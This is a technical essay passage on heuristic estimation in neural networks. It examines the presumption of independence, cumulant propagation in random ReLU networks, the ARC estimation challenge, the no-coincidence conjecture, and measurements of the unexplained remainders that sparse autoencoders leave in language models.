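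Sampling needs far fewer runs to reach a given absolute error when a random ReLU network is deep, because the network's outputs vary little from one input to another. By one estimate, the variance of the output over random inputs is only about 0.04 after 32 layers, when the average squared output is about 1. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proves a related result about randomness in the weights. With a natural choice of settings, the outputs of a wide random network are nearly independent exactly when its activation function is non-linear and averages zero over a standard normal input. ReLU averages 0.40, so it fails this condition, but a version shifted down by that amount meets it.

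In mid-2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on ARC's methods. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the average outputs within a fixed budget of operations. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC says that its methods "break down as the depth grows", but that it strongly expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The first main round used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling.

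For the second round, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This reduces L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, which would lower the conjectured limit on the error by a factor of 512 for K = 3.

*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), whose text Claude Opus 5 wrote, describes a first-round entry that carries means, covariances and a low-compute summary of the third cumulants through all 32 layers, with corrections learned from other random networks. Carrying the full third cumulants would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the entire compute budget. The entry's mean squared error was 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, while quasi-Monte Carlo sampling with the same number of operations achieved 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. But when Pepper gave a closely related version the true means and covariances at every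 layer, its error fell to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, well below that of sampling. The step from one layer to the next is therefore accurate enough if its inputs are right, and most of the error comes from inaccuracies carried over from earlier layers.

Another team tried to keep more of the important information without computing every cumulant. Its results are summarised in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's summary of the contest papers, written with help from a language model. The team found that the error of the factorised algorithm grew with depth roughly as L^2.7 for K = 3 and L^4.1 for K = 4, close to the conjectured powers of 3 and 4. Its own estimator tracks cumulants up to order 3 and reconstructs the fourth-order ones at each layer from at most four patterns in the covariances. At 32 layers, this estimator had about half the error of the factorised algorithm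 with K = 4 and used roughly a two-hundredth of the compute, but its error was still nearly eight times that of quasi-Monte Carlo sampling.

### Cases without a theorem

No one knows whether an estimator that doesn't sample can match one that does as depth grows without limit, or even as depth grows in proportion to width. Wu and colleagues believe an estimator that doesn't sample could have an error that does not increase with depth, but they have not found one.

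For a network of fixed width, sampling can reach any error target, however small, with more runs. The only way to refine cumulant propagation is to go to higher orders, and the theorems don't establish that this helps at fixed width, because they rely on the width growing as the error shrinks. In experiments with narrow networks, higher orders sometimes made the estimates worse, so they may not help.

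The theorems also do not cover non-Gaussian or dependent weights. Even weak dependence can change the sizes in the table. Suppose a tenth of the variance of each unit's weights comes from a pattern shared by all the units in a layer, and the rest is independent. If the inputs to the layer are independent with equal variances, any two of its units have a correlation of about 0.1, however wide the layer is. With fully independent weights, the typical correlation would be 0.06 at width 256 and 0.01 at width 10,000. An estimator that set the covariances from the shared pattern to zero would make an error that remained at any width, much like the error in the ablation, and the theorems give no indication that these covariances need to be tracked.

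## The argument for presuming independence and the objections to each premise

For wide random networks, Wu and colleagues could calculate how large the neglected terms are. Nobody can do that for the error terms of a trained network, so setting their covariances to zero rests on a more general argument about how to guess. It has four premises:

1. The analyst needs a best guess, even where nobody can prove anything useful.
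2. If there is no reason to expect a positive or a negative correlation, the right guess is zero.
3. If a correlation is real, it has a reason that somebody could state.
4. Once somebody states the reason, the estimator will revise its estimate accordingly.

### Whether to guess at all

Instead of presuming independence, an analyst could give a range or decline to answer, as a proof verifier does. If two events each happen half the time, the probability that both happen is certain to be between 0 and 1/2, but ranges like this stay wide however many events there are. If each of the 256 output bits of SHA-256 is zero half the time, the range for the probability that all of them are zero is still 0 to 1/2, whereas presuming independence gives 2⁻²⁵⁶. If the analyst declines to answer, later calculations are affected too. An estimate for a late layer depends on thousands of covariances in earlier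 ones, and it can't be computed if even one of them is missing.

The analyst can't simply take the middle of the range either, because the resulting estimates can be inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues consider an estimator that averages the best proven lower and upper bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The best proven bounds on the product AB are then 0 and 1, so the estimator puts it at 1/2. It gives the same answer for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of the four products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so their sum is 1, but the four estimates sum to 2. Presuming independence gives an estimate of 1/4 for each product, so the estimates sum to 1.

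There is a good case for guessing, but a guess alone may not be enough. Someone deciding whether a network is safe to deploy needs to know the estimated failure rate and how likely a new consideration is to overturn it. Christiano and colleagues allow that a reasonable estimator might set aside some probability for structure nobody has noticed. They give no rule for how much, and are more interested in whether such structure exists.

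### Why zero, and zero for which parts

Christiano and colleagues say that anyone committed to guessing a covariance will almost inevitably guess zero, because they have no reason to favour either sign. If the covariance is as likely to be 0.2 as −0.2, its average is zero, which is also the guess with the smallest expected squared error.

This reasoning supports zero as an estimate of the covariance, but using that zero to calculate other quantities can give wrong estimates. For example, the covariance of two ReLU outputs is about 0.25ρ + 0.08ρ², where ρ is the correlation of their inputs. If ρ is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, this averages 0.02, but setting ρ = 0 gives 0. Assuming zero correlation is therefore a mistake when we expect strong correlations of unknown sign.

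A more serious objection is that the guess depends on how the analyst divides a quantity into parts. Let X and Y be error terms from two successive steps of a computation, and let S = X + Y be their total. One analyst works with X and Y and presumes they are unrelated, which implies Cov(X, S) = Var(X). Another works with X and S and presumes those are unrelated, which implies Cov(X, Y) = −Var(X). Guessing zero for either pair therefore implies a non-zero value for the other. The first analyst can object that S depends on X because it is defined as X + Y, but the second can equally define Y as S − X, so that Y is the term defined using X.

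Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, present a case in which three applications of the presumption give different answers. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products. Each product takes one entry from every row, with no two from the same column, and the sum covers every such choice. For a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. For large tables, nobody knows a fast way to calculate it. One can estimate it by pretending that each row picks its column independently, that each column picks its row independently, or that every pick of a row or a column is independent. For a table with rows (2, −1) and (1, 0), the results are:

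| What the estimate treats as independent | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The column picked in each row | 1/2 × product of the row sums | 0.5 |
| The row picked in each column | 1/2 × product of the column sums | −1.5 |
| Every pick of a row or a column | 1/8 × square of the total | 0.5 |

The true permanent is −1. All three estimates presume independence and none involves a mistake, yet they disagree even about the sign.

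A defender can reply that an estimator should take all three estimates into account. Christiano and colleagues met the same conflict in 2022 in a similar sum, over all the round trips through a set of points. They reconciled the estimates by presuming independence again, between the corrections that the rows and columns make to the cruder estimate. For permanents, this method multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the estimate from the total. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the row, column and total estimates are 10.5, 12 and 12.5. The combined estimate is 10.08, and the true permanent is 10. However, the reasoning only works for positive entries. With mixed signs, one has to estimate the positive and negative products separately, and the relative error can be large if they nearly cancel. Someone also has to notice that the quantity can be split in several ways.

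### Maximum entropy

A common defence of zero is that it adds the least information to what the analyst already knows. The entropy of a distribution is

Σ p × log₂(1/p),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. It is the average surprise in bits, and it is larger the more evenly the probability is spread. Consider two units that are each on for half of all inputs, and let t be the probability that both are on. The four combinations of on and off have probabilities t, 1/2 − t, 1/2 − t and t. The entropy is 1 bit if t = 1/2, 1.72 bits if t = 0.4, and 2 bits if t = 1/4, which is the maximum. Choosing the distribution with the most entropy therefore means treating the units as independent. The same holds whenever only the separate distributions are known, because the joint entropy of two quantities is the sum of their entropies minus the information that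 each gives about the other.

This gives the default a precise justification, but it doesn't settle how to divide a quantity into parts. Someone who knows the distributions of X and Y will conclude that they are independent, and someone who knows those of X and S will conclude the same about X and S. The result also depends on the choice of scale. Maximum entropy produces a Gaussian for a quantity if the mean and variance of that quantity are given. If the mean and variance of its logarithm are given instead, the logarithm is Gaussian and the quantity itself has a long upper tail.

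Maximum entropy can also be too hard to compute. Suppose we have six variables and know the joint distribution of every five of them. A maximum-entropy distribution for all six exists, unlike in the earlier example with a missing sixth cumulant, but Christiano and colleagues know of no fast way to approximate the average product of the variables under it.

Even where maximum entropy works, it describes what the analyst doesn't know, and the actual covariances may be far from the values that maximize the analyst's uncertainty.

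### Errors that an estimator cannot predict

The 2024 paper instead judges whether a guess is reasonable by a principle of unpredictable errors, under which an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If an estimate was predictably too low, the estimator should already have raised it. Ideal Bayesian reasoners, who update their probabilities by the rules of probability theory, have this property because their current estimate is always their best guess about their future estimate. By this standard, zero is a reasonable guess for a covariance as long as the arguments considered so far don't indicate whether it is positive or negative.

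Christiano and colleagues examine four ways to make this precise. Ẽ(Y, Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′, Π₁ and Π₂ are subsets of Π.

| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Iterated estimation | Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′) |
| Error orthogonality | Ẽ((Y − Ẽ(Y, Π)) × Ẽ(X, Π₁), Π₂) = 0 |
| 1-accuracy | Y − Ẽ(Y, Π) averages zero |
| Self-accuracy | (Y − Ẽ(Y, Π)) × Ẽ(Y, Π′) averages zero |

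Iterated estimation and error orthogonality are conditions on an estimator's predictions about its own estimates and errors. In the example with the digits of square roots, the estimate starts at 90 and rises to 90.5 after the first digit. Iterated estimation requires that, before the digit is known, the estimator's prediction of its next estimate is also 90. Error orthogonality requires that the estimator predicts no correlation between its error on Y and its estimate of any other quantity X. If there were a correlation, adding a multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

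An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by detecting queries about its own future estimates and returning its current estimate, which would not make its other estimates more reasonable. Both conditions also require the estimator to reason about its own program, so they provide little guidance on what it should output in simple cases.

The two accuracy conditions avoid this by averaging the actual error over many similar quantities. Both can hold even when the estimate leaves out useful information. Let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables, and take 3c₂ as the estimate. Its error is 2c₁, which averages zero and is unrelated to the estimate, so both conditions hold. But c₁ determines the error, so an analyst who is shown c₁ should add 2c₁ to the estimate. A good estimator would have to be accurate in this sense with respect to every argument it receives.

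This is hard even in simple cases. The average product of 20 jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero is a sum of 654,729,075 products of covariances, and a short argument can cover a large, structured share of them. The obvious way to combine two such arguments is linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of their estimates with the smallest average squared error. But the weights depend on how many products the two arguments have in common, and Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about computation, that no fast method can count these in general.

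For permanents, regression is feasible but can give absurd answers. Over random 2 × 2 tables with independent standard normal entries, the best weighted sum of the three estimates and a constant is

row estimate + column estimate − estimate from the total + 1/2.

For a table with rows (3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), the row and column estimates both equal the true permanent, 0.31. The weighted sum is −0.24, although a table of positive numbers cannot have a negative permanent. Multiplying and dividing the estimates, as before, always gives a positive answer for such tables but fails the accuracy conditions. ARC therefore rejected accuracy as a formal version of the principle and left open the question of the right version.

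Accuracy would be difficult to apply to a trained network because it refers to an average over similar quantities, and nobody knows which collection of networks a particular trained network should be treated as a random member of.

### Whether every real correlation has a reason

The presumption of independence will sometimes be wrong, and only an argument that the quantities are related can correct it. If two quantities could be strongly correlated for no reason, there would be no such argument to find. In 2023, the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a no-coincidence principle, under which any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The no-coincidence conjecture, which has several versions, is the claim that something like this principle is true.

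Many small correlations probably have no reason worth stating, but they may do little harm. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of error terms made the standard deviation of their total about ten times larger. If the signs of those correlations were random, their contributions would nearly cancel, and the standard deviation would typically change by less than 1 per cent. So the default mainly requires that there be reasons for correlations whose contributions add up rather than cancel. But the cancellation relies on the signs being unrelated to one another, which is another presumption of independence.

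The main evidence that reasons exist comes from number theory. Christiano and colleagues sampled from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in the field and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument, based on presuming independence, for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. Treating the primes as a random set was enough for about 30 per cent. They think an expert could probably exceed 90 per cent, but warn against taking the figures too seriously, since they judged their own arguments and had no way to measure how often one can argue equally well for a false statement. Mathematicians also believe a statement enough to call it a conjecture partly because of heuristic arguments, so a list of conjectures may over-represent the cases where such arguments work.

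A better test starts from a regularity that the default gets wrong and checks whether a reason turns up. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 than a remainder of 1. Among the primes below 100, the counts are 13 and 11. The group with remainder 3 is ahead at almost every point where one stops counting, although without further information one would expect the two groups to be equally common. Heuristically, the primes and their powers taken together should divide evenly between the two remainders. The square of every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1, so slightly fewer primes should leave that remainder to balance the squares. Christiano and colleagues believe that nobody recognised this argument until many decades after Chebyshev. The pattern follows from a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproven.

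They believe that mathematicians have adequately explained a large majority of the well-studied regularities of this kind, and that unexplained ones would attract too much interest to be forgotten. They think the best candidate for an exception is that the standard axioms of set theory seem to be consistent. There are infinitely many proofs, so if each had an independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly would. They leave open whether a heuristic argument can explain why this doesn't happen.

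### Fermat's equation and SHA-256

Even if every correlation has a reason, it may be very hard to find. Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. To see what the default predicts for n = 3, fix a and suppose that b is no larger than a. The sum a³ + b³ then lies between a³ and 2a³. Of the a³ numbers in this range, a have the form a³ + b³ and about 0.26a are cubes. If the two properties are independent, the expected number that have both is

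a³ × (a/a³) × (0.26a/a³) = 0.26/a.

Adding this over all values of a gives a total that grows without limit, though very slowly. If we also treat different values of a as independent, there are infinitely many solutions with probability 1. Christiano and colleagues calculate that there should be about three with a and b up to a million. There are none, but the same reasoning gives that outcome about a 5 per cent chance, so even a search that large would not have clearly refuted the estimate.

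The estimate fails because solutions for different values of a are related. A formula turns any solution into a larger one that is not just a multiple of it. It is much harder to show that every large solution must come from a smaller one this way, but it can be done, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. This lowers the probability of a solution from 1 to 0. The formula is not apparent from the original calculation, so someone who did not know it would have had no more reason to doubt this estimate than the one for twin primes.

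Failures like this seem to be unusual. For n = 4, the expected number of solutions stays small, and the default correctly favours there being none, with a 2.8 per cent chance of a solution. Four successive corrections change this to 2.3, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.2 per cent, so none of them matters much. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. The default predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly, and here Euler was wrong. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution is

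95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

SHA-256 is different. The lack of known correlations is good evidence for independence here, because the designers tried to remove any exploitable structure and other experts have looked for correlations. If we presume independence, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs produces an output of all zeros. Arguments that change the estimated probability of a random input producing that output by about 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but one that raised it to 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in code-breaking.

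Cryptographers' experience is another reason not to presume independence carelessly. According to Christiano and colleagues, simple functions usually have plenty of structure even if none is obvious, and picking one that merely looks random rarely produces a secure design. If so, failing to see a relation at first glance is weak evidence that there is none, and usually nobody has examined the error terms of a trained network more closely than that.

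### A version of the conjecture for circuits

ARC has stated a version of the no-coincidence conjecture that mathematicians could in principle prove or refute. It concerns random reversible circuits, which map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings and never give two inputs the same output. The striking property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. The expected number of such cases is therefore about 1,024, and if the outputs behave like independent random strings, the chance of having none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

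According to the conjecture, there is a fast program that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation and decides whether to accept the explanation. For every circuit with the property, the program accepts at least one explanation, while for at least 99 per cent of random circuits it accepts none. Explanations need not be proofs, because the program may wrongly accept one for up to about 1 per cent of random circuits, vastly more than the share that have the property.

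Dunbar and Aaronson write that the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect them inside AI models too. They propose testing the idea on wide random neural networks, where the striking property would be that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. This would be a real coincidence only if the outputs for different inputs were nearly independent. Their theorem on random networks shows that this condition rules out ordinary ReLU networks but allows activation functions that average zero, such as tanh. For most of these functions, the width has to grow exponentially with depth. They leave the conjecture itself open.

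A proof of the conjecture would guarantee that an explanation exists and that a program can check it, but finding the explanation might still take too long to be practical. Dunbar and Aaronson note that someone can use cryptography to obscure how a model works. A correlation in such a model may have a good explanation that no analyst could recover from the weights.

### When correct arguments mislead

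The fourth premise is useful only if new arguments tend to improve the estimate. A single correct argument can make it worse, as in the earlier example of z₁² − z₂², but arguments help on average if they are chosen without regard to whether they raise or lower the estimate. Let A, B and C each be 1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. With no arguments, Christiano and colleagues would have an estimator put A + B + C at 0. Learning the value of A makes the estimate worse a quarter of the time, but lowers the average squared error from 3 to 2.

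Arguments chosen because they push the estimate in one direction can distort it much more. Suppose that on some input, each of the 10,000 error terms is either 0.01 or −0.01, and they really are unrelated. Their total will usually be within 2 of zero. Someone who wants a high estimate can calculate and submit only the 5,000 or so positive terms. Every calculation is correct, yet the estimate rises to about 50. It gets close to the true total again only when somebody calculates most of the negative terms as well. Proofs do not have this weakness, because a valid proof can only tighten a bound, regardless of who supplies it or why.

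Letting an opponent reply doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each term in a long sum has a one in three chance of being 2 and is otherwise −1, so its expected value is zero. Two debaters take turns revealing terms, one only 2s and the other only −1s. After 1,000 turns each, the estimate is 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, because each 2 moves it twice as far as each −1. For some infinite sums, this kind of debate drives the estimate towards infinity even though the true value is finite. For some quantities provably between −1 and 1, selected arguments can push the estimate back and forth between those limits forever.

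A reasoner who knew how someone had selected the arguments could allow for it, but a heuristic estimator, as Christiano and colleagues define it, is given only the arguments. They think the worst failures are limited to badly behaved quantities, and say that if every quantity were vulnerable, this would call the whole project of formalising heuristic arguments into question. They also want an estimator to reject spurious arguments. If an estimator let people prove any property of the primes and then treated the primes as a random set with that property, a clever choice of property could support any conclusion.

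### Six properties and no known estimator that has them

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- **Constants:** the estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- **Linearity:** the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs:** once someone has supplied a proof that X is at least zero, no further argument can make the estimate of X negative.
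- **Irrelevant arguments:** an argument that has nothing to do with X does not change the estimate of X.
- **Repetition and order:** submitting the same arguments twice, or in a different order, makes no difference.
- **Presumption of independence:** if no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and did not claim that these properties would be enough to make an estimator reasonable. Taking the midpoint of proven bounds violates linearity. Cumulant propagation has every property except respect for proofs, and Neyman showed that if P ≠ PP, no fast estimator can have the other properties and a strong form of that one. ARC still described a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm when it summarised its work in October 2024.

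Two of the properties have no formal definition, because nobody has specified when an argument is irrelevant or what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related. An analyst who treats two error terms as unrelated therefore has to rely on judgement.

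## Whether the unexplained part of a trained network behaves like random noise

In a network with random weights, errors mostly cancel because each layer's weights are independent of the errors that reach it. Training removes the guarantee of independence because the optimiser adjusts all the weights together to lower the loss. Any error term that affects the output also affects the loss, so the optimiser shapes the error terms too, including those no one has analysed.

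### How training relates error terms to one another

Suppose again that 10,000 error terms, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, add up to an error in an output score. If they are uncorrelated, the total has a variance of 1. If fluctuations of that size raise the loss, training will tend to reduce them, and it can do so without making any single term smaller. For the standard deviation of the total to fall from 1 to 0.1, its variance has to fall to 0.01. If c is the average covariance of a pair, this requires

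10,000 × 0.0001 + 2 × 49,995,000 × c = 0.01,

so c is about −10⁻⁸, which is a correlation of −0.0001. Detecting that in a single pair would take hundreds of millions of inputs. Presuming independence here makes the total error look ten times larger than it is.

The terms can also be part of a computation that the explanation leaves out. Suppose half of a network's inputs are in French, and each of the 10,000 terms averages 0.001 on French text and −0.001 on other text. Language then accounts for only 1 per cent of each term's variance, but the total averages 10 on French text and −10 on the rest. Later layers may use that total to distinguish French from other text, even though each term looks like noise on its own.

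In both examples, the correlations are too weak to find by checking pairs of terms, but their combined effect is large and easy to measure. Testing the terms together therefore makes more sense.

### Replacing the unexplained part

The most direct test is to replace the unexplained part, run the network, and see whether its behaviour changes. The replacement can be random values of the same size, or the values that the same part took on another, randomly chosen input. The second method, called resampling, keeps each term's distribution but breaks its connection to the current input.

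Resampling all the terms from one other input tests less than resampling each term from a different input. In the French example, when all the terms come from one other text, their total is still about 10 or −10, though often for the wrong language. This tests only whether the terms as a group are unrelated to everything else. Taking each term from a different text reduces the standard deviation of the total to about 1, so it also tests the default presumption that the terms are unrelated to one another.

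Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is a systematic form of this test. The analyst first writes down which parts of the network matter and what information each one carries. A program then replaces the values of each important part with values from another input for which that information is the same. It replaces the values of the remaining parts with values from any input. If the average loss stays about the same, the explanation passes the test.

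However, a wrong explanation can pass if its errors cancel in the average. Suppose a network's right answer would lead by 5 on every question without an overlooked part, which adds 2 to the lead on history questions and subtracts 2 on science questions. If the two subjects are equally common, the lead is 7 on half of the questions and 3 on the other half. Resampling the overlooked part changes which questions get which lead, but still leaves half with 7 and half with 3. If the loss depends only on the lead, the average loss does not change, so causal scrubbing would accept an explanation in which this part is noise.

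Calling the part noise does no harm to someone who wants only the average loss over these questions. But it would lead them to expect an average lead of 5 on a test of only science questions, where the true lead is 3. Comparing the network's outputs before and after replacement on each input separately would reveal the problem. Researchers usually make this comparison with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

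Testing random replacements also reveals little about the worst combinations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a method by Bushnaq and colleagues that splits about 28 million weights of a small language model into 38,912 simple components. For each input, the method marks the components that don't matter, and it trains the decomposition so that removing any combination of them should leave the output unchanged. A 320-step search for harmful combinations still found some that changed the output drastically, which random removals would be unlikely to find. The network may never produce anything equivalent on ordinary inputs, so the result counts against a guarantee more than against an estimate of average behaviour.

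### Comparing an autoencoder's errors with random ones

Most measurements of unexplained remainders in language models come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that approximates the activations at one layer, a list of numbers x, by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. A typical one has 16,000 directions and uses about 60 of them for any one token. This splits the activations into two parts,

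x = SAE(x) + e,

where SAE(x) is the reconstruction and e is the remainder, which researchers also call dark matter. Training makes e small while limiting the number of directions in use. The hope is that each direction stands for a feature that people can recognise.

The unexplained remainder is too large to ignore. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao and colleagues found that running a model on a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions can hurt its performance as much as cutting its pretraining compute to a tenth. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that when a related method traced how features in an 18-layer model influence one another, 39 per cent of the weighted influence passed through error terms.

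*SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) compares the errors of sparse autoencoders with random ones. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small, an early language model, with their reconstructions, and separately with random points as far from the original activations as the reconstructions were. Over two million tokens, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. An autoencoder's errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated, while the random ones are not. This can't fully explain the gap, because it remained when he replaced the activations of only one token.

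His random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose later layers respond to only 77 of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's activations. About a tenth of the squared length of his random errors would lie in those dimensions, but nearly all of it might if the errors varied most in the same directions as real activations.

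Lee and Heimersheim (2024) therefore repeated the comparison in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, using random errors with the same covariances as real activations. At layer 6, these random errors changed the predictions about as much as the autoencoder's errors did. At other layers, the autoencoder's errors sometimes had more effect and sometimes less, and Lee and Heimersheim say this variation remains unexplained.

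This result supports a limited version of the default. Treating every coordinate of the remainder as independent noise of equal size greatly underestimates its effect, but a Gaussian with suitable covariances comes close to matching it at some layers. Covariance propagation makes the same kind of approximation. However, the agreement is only between averages over many tokens. On single tokens, Gurnee found that many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random error, and others did far more.

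The effect of the remainder also depends on how the autoencoder was trained. Some autoencoders are trained to preserve the model's predictions rather than only its activations. Lee and Heimersheim found that errors in the directions these autoencoders leave unexplained have little effect until they are quite large, and then the effect rises steeply. These autoencoders can therefore make large errors that do less harm than random errors of the same size, presumably because training favoured errors that have little effect on later layers.

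### Structure in the remainder

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how well a linear formula can predict, from an activation, the remainder that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They used about 247,000 activations from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models, fitted the formula on 150,000 and tested it on the rest. Depending on the autoencoder, the formula predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the variance of the remainder. A similar formula predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variance of the remainder's squared length.

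Some of this predictability is unavoidable. The remainder is x minus the reconstruction, so for any one coordinate,

Cov(e, x) = Cov(e, SAE(x)) + Var(e).

Because e is part of x, it is correlated with x even if it is uncorrelated with the reconstruction. If the remainder makes up 20 per cent of a coordinate's variance, that coordinate alone predicts 20 per cent of the remainder's variance. A high figure does not by itself contradict the presumption that the remainder is unrelated to the explained part, but it does mean that a simple formula can find structure in the remainder. Engels and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder mostly fails to learn large sets of directions.

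The remainder's predictable length is a bigger problem for presuming independence. If the remainder is long on some inputs and short on others, many of its coordinates tend to be large on the same inputs. They can still be uncorrelated, because their signs can vary. A Gaussian with the right covariances would then underestimate how often the total error is very large. Larger and smaller autoencoders also mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. An analyst could follow Tao's advanced heuristic and treat the coordinates as independent only once the expected length is known.

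After Engels and colleagues removed the linearly predictable part of the error, the remainder hardly shrank with larger dictionaries in the middle layers. This nonlinear error still raises the model's loss, roughly in proportion to the error's size. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the network predict 4 to 14 per cent of it, so errors at one layer are somewhat related to what happens at another.

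*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated this analysis with autoencoders that specialise in clinical text. These autoencoders left a smaller remainder than general-purpose ones, and a linear formula could predict less of it. Part of the structure that Engels and colleagues found therefore seems to come from features that a better autoencoder can learn. A remainder that no linear formula predicts can still contain nonlinear structure, so it is not necessarily random.

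Part of the remainder may be noise. An autoencoder's error falls as its dictionary grows, but it seems to level off above zero. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the error for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. On that curve, the unexplained share of the variance is 31 per cent with 16,000 directions and 22 per cent with a million, and it never falls below 18.6 per cent. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations contain a dense component, such as Gaussian noise, that no sparse dictionary can describe efficiently. In support, they trained autoencoders on pure Gaussian noise. Their fitted curves imply that a dictionary ten times as large reduces the error by only about 9 per cent on noise, compared with 45 per cent of the reducible error on GPT-2 small's activations. A noise component is therefore plausible, but dense structure that the model uses could also make the error level off.

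### Small remainders and large effects

The size of the unexplained part is a poor guide to how much it matters. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on how a language model represents concepts. They isolated the component of a concept's activation pattern that most directly affects which words the model is likely to produce. This component made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. When they swapped it for the same component of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest of the pattern instead. An explanation could therefore have captured more than 90 per cent of the variance and still missed the mechanism behind this task. The experiment used proprietary models, and the survey found no replication.

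The opposite also happens. According to the same survey, Braun and colleagues found by resampling that the direction with the most variance at one point in a model had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder had used 593 dictionary entries for this direction.

If errors from different layers or tokens were unrelated, the variance of their sum would be the sum of their variances. *ReSAE* (2026) tested autoencoders that first remove a linearly predictable component of the activations and then learn a dictionary for the rest. These explain less of the variance than ordinary autoencoders, but they increase the model's loss less when they replace the activations at several layers at once. The unexplained variance at each layer is therefore not enough to determine how much the errors together increase the loss.

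*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) studies how errors accumulate across tokens. It defines errors as the differences between a model's internal values and those of an ideal model that never makes mistakes. The paper's analysis of the architecture suggests that errors on different output tokens are correlated. If they were independent and each token were wrong with probability r, the chance of getting l tokens right would be (1 − r)ˡ. When the context tokens come from a limited set, the variance of the error can grow with the square of the length rather than in proportion to it. Doubling the length then doubles the typical error, whereas it would raise the error by only about 40 per cent if errors were independent.

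A small remainder also does not show that the explanation is right. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. The autoencoders explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 9 per cent of the true features. On activations from real language models, autoencoders whose directions stayed fixed at random values scored nearly as well on interpretability as fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that autoencoders often score about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones. An explanation can therefore score well without finding what training added. When that happens, the computation it missed may be spread across both the explained part and the remainder.

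### Estimating the average output of a trained network

Presuming independence can give a good enough estimate even if the unexplained part has structure, provided the structure doesn't affect the quantity being estimated. For example, Gabriel Wu's max-of-K estimate was accurate despite several false independence assumptions, but the network had a single attention layer and an easy task.

Earlier researchers applied covariance propagation to neural networks. According to Wu and colleagues, Wright and colleagues (2024) derived formulas that apply to ReLU networks, and Kuang and Lin (2026) calculated the covariances between different units exactly. The exact covariances should matter more in trained networks than in wide random ones.

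Fischer and colleagues (2022) used propagated statistics to train small networks, including some that recognise handwritten digits. They described each class of image by its means and covariances and adjusted the weights to lower the loss calculated from these, without running individual images through the network. Their results indicate that means and covariances can carry enough information to learn a simple task. The results do not establish that the estimates stay accurate in general, because minimising the estimated loss also favours weights for which the estimate is too low.

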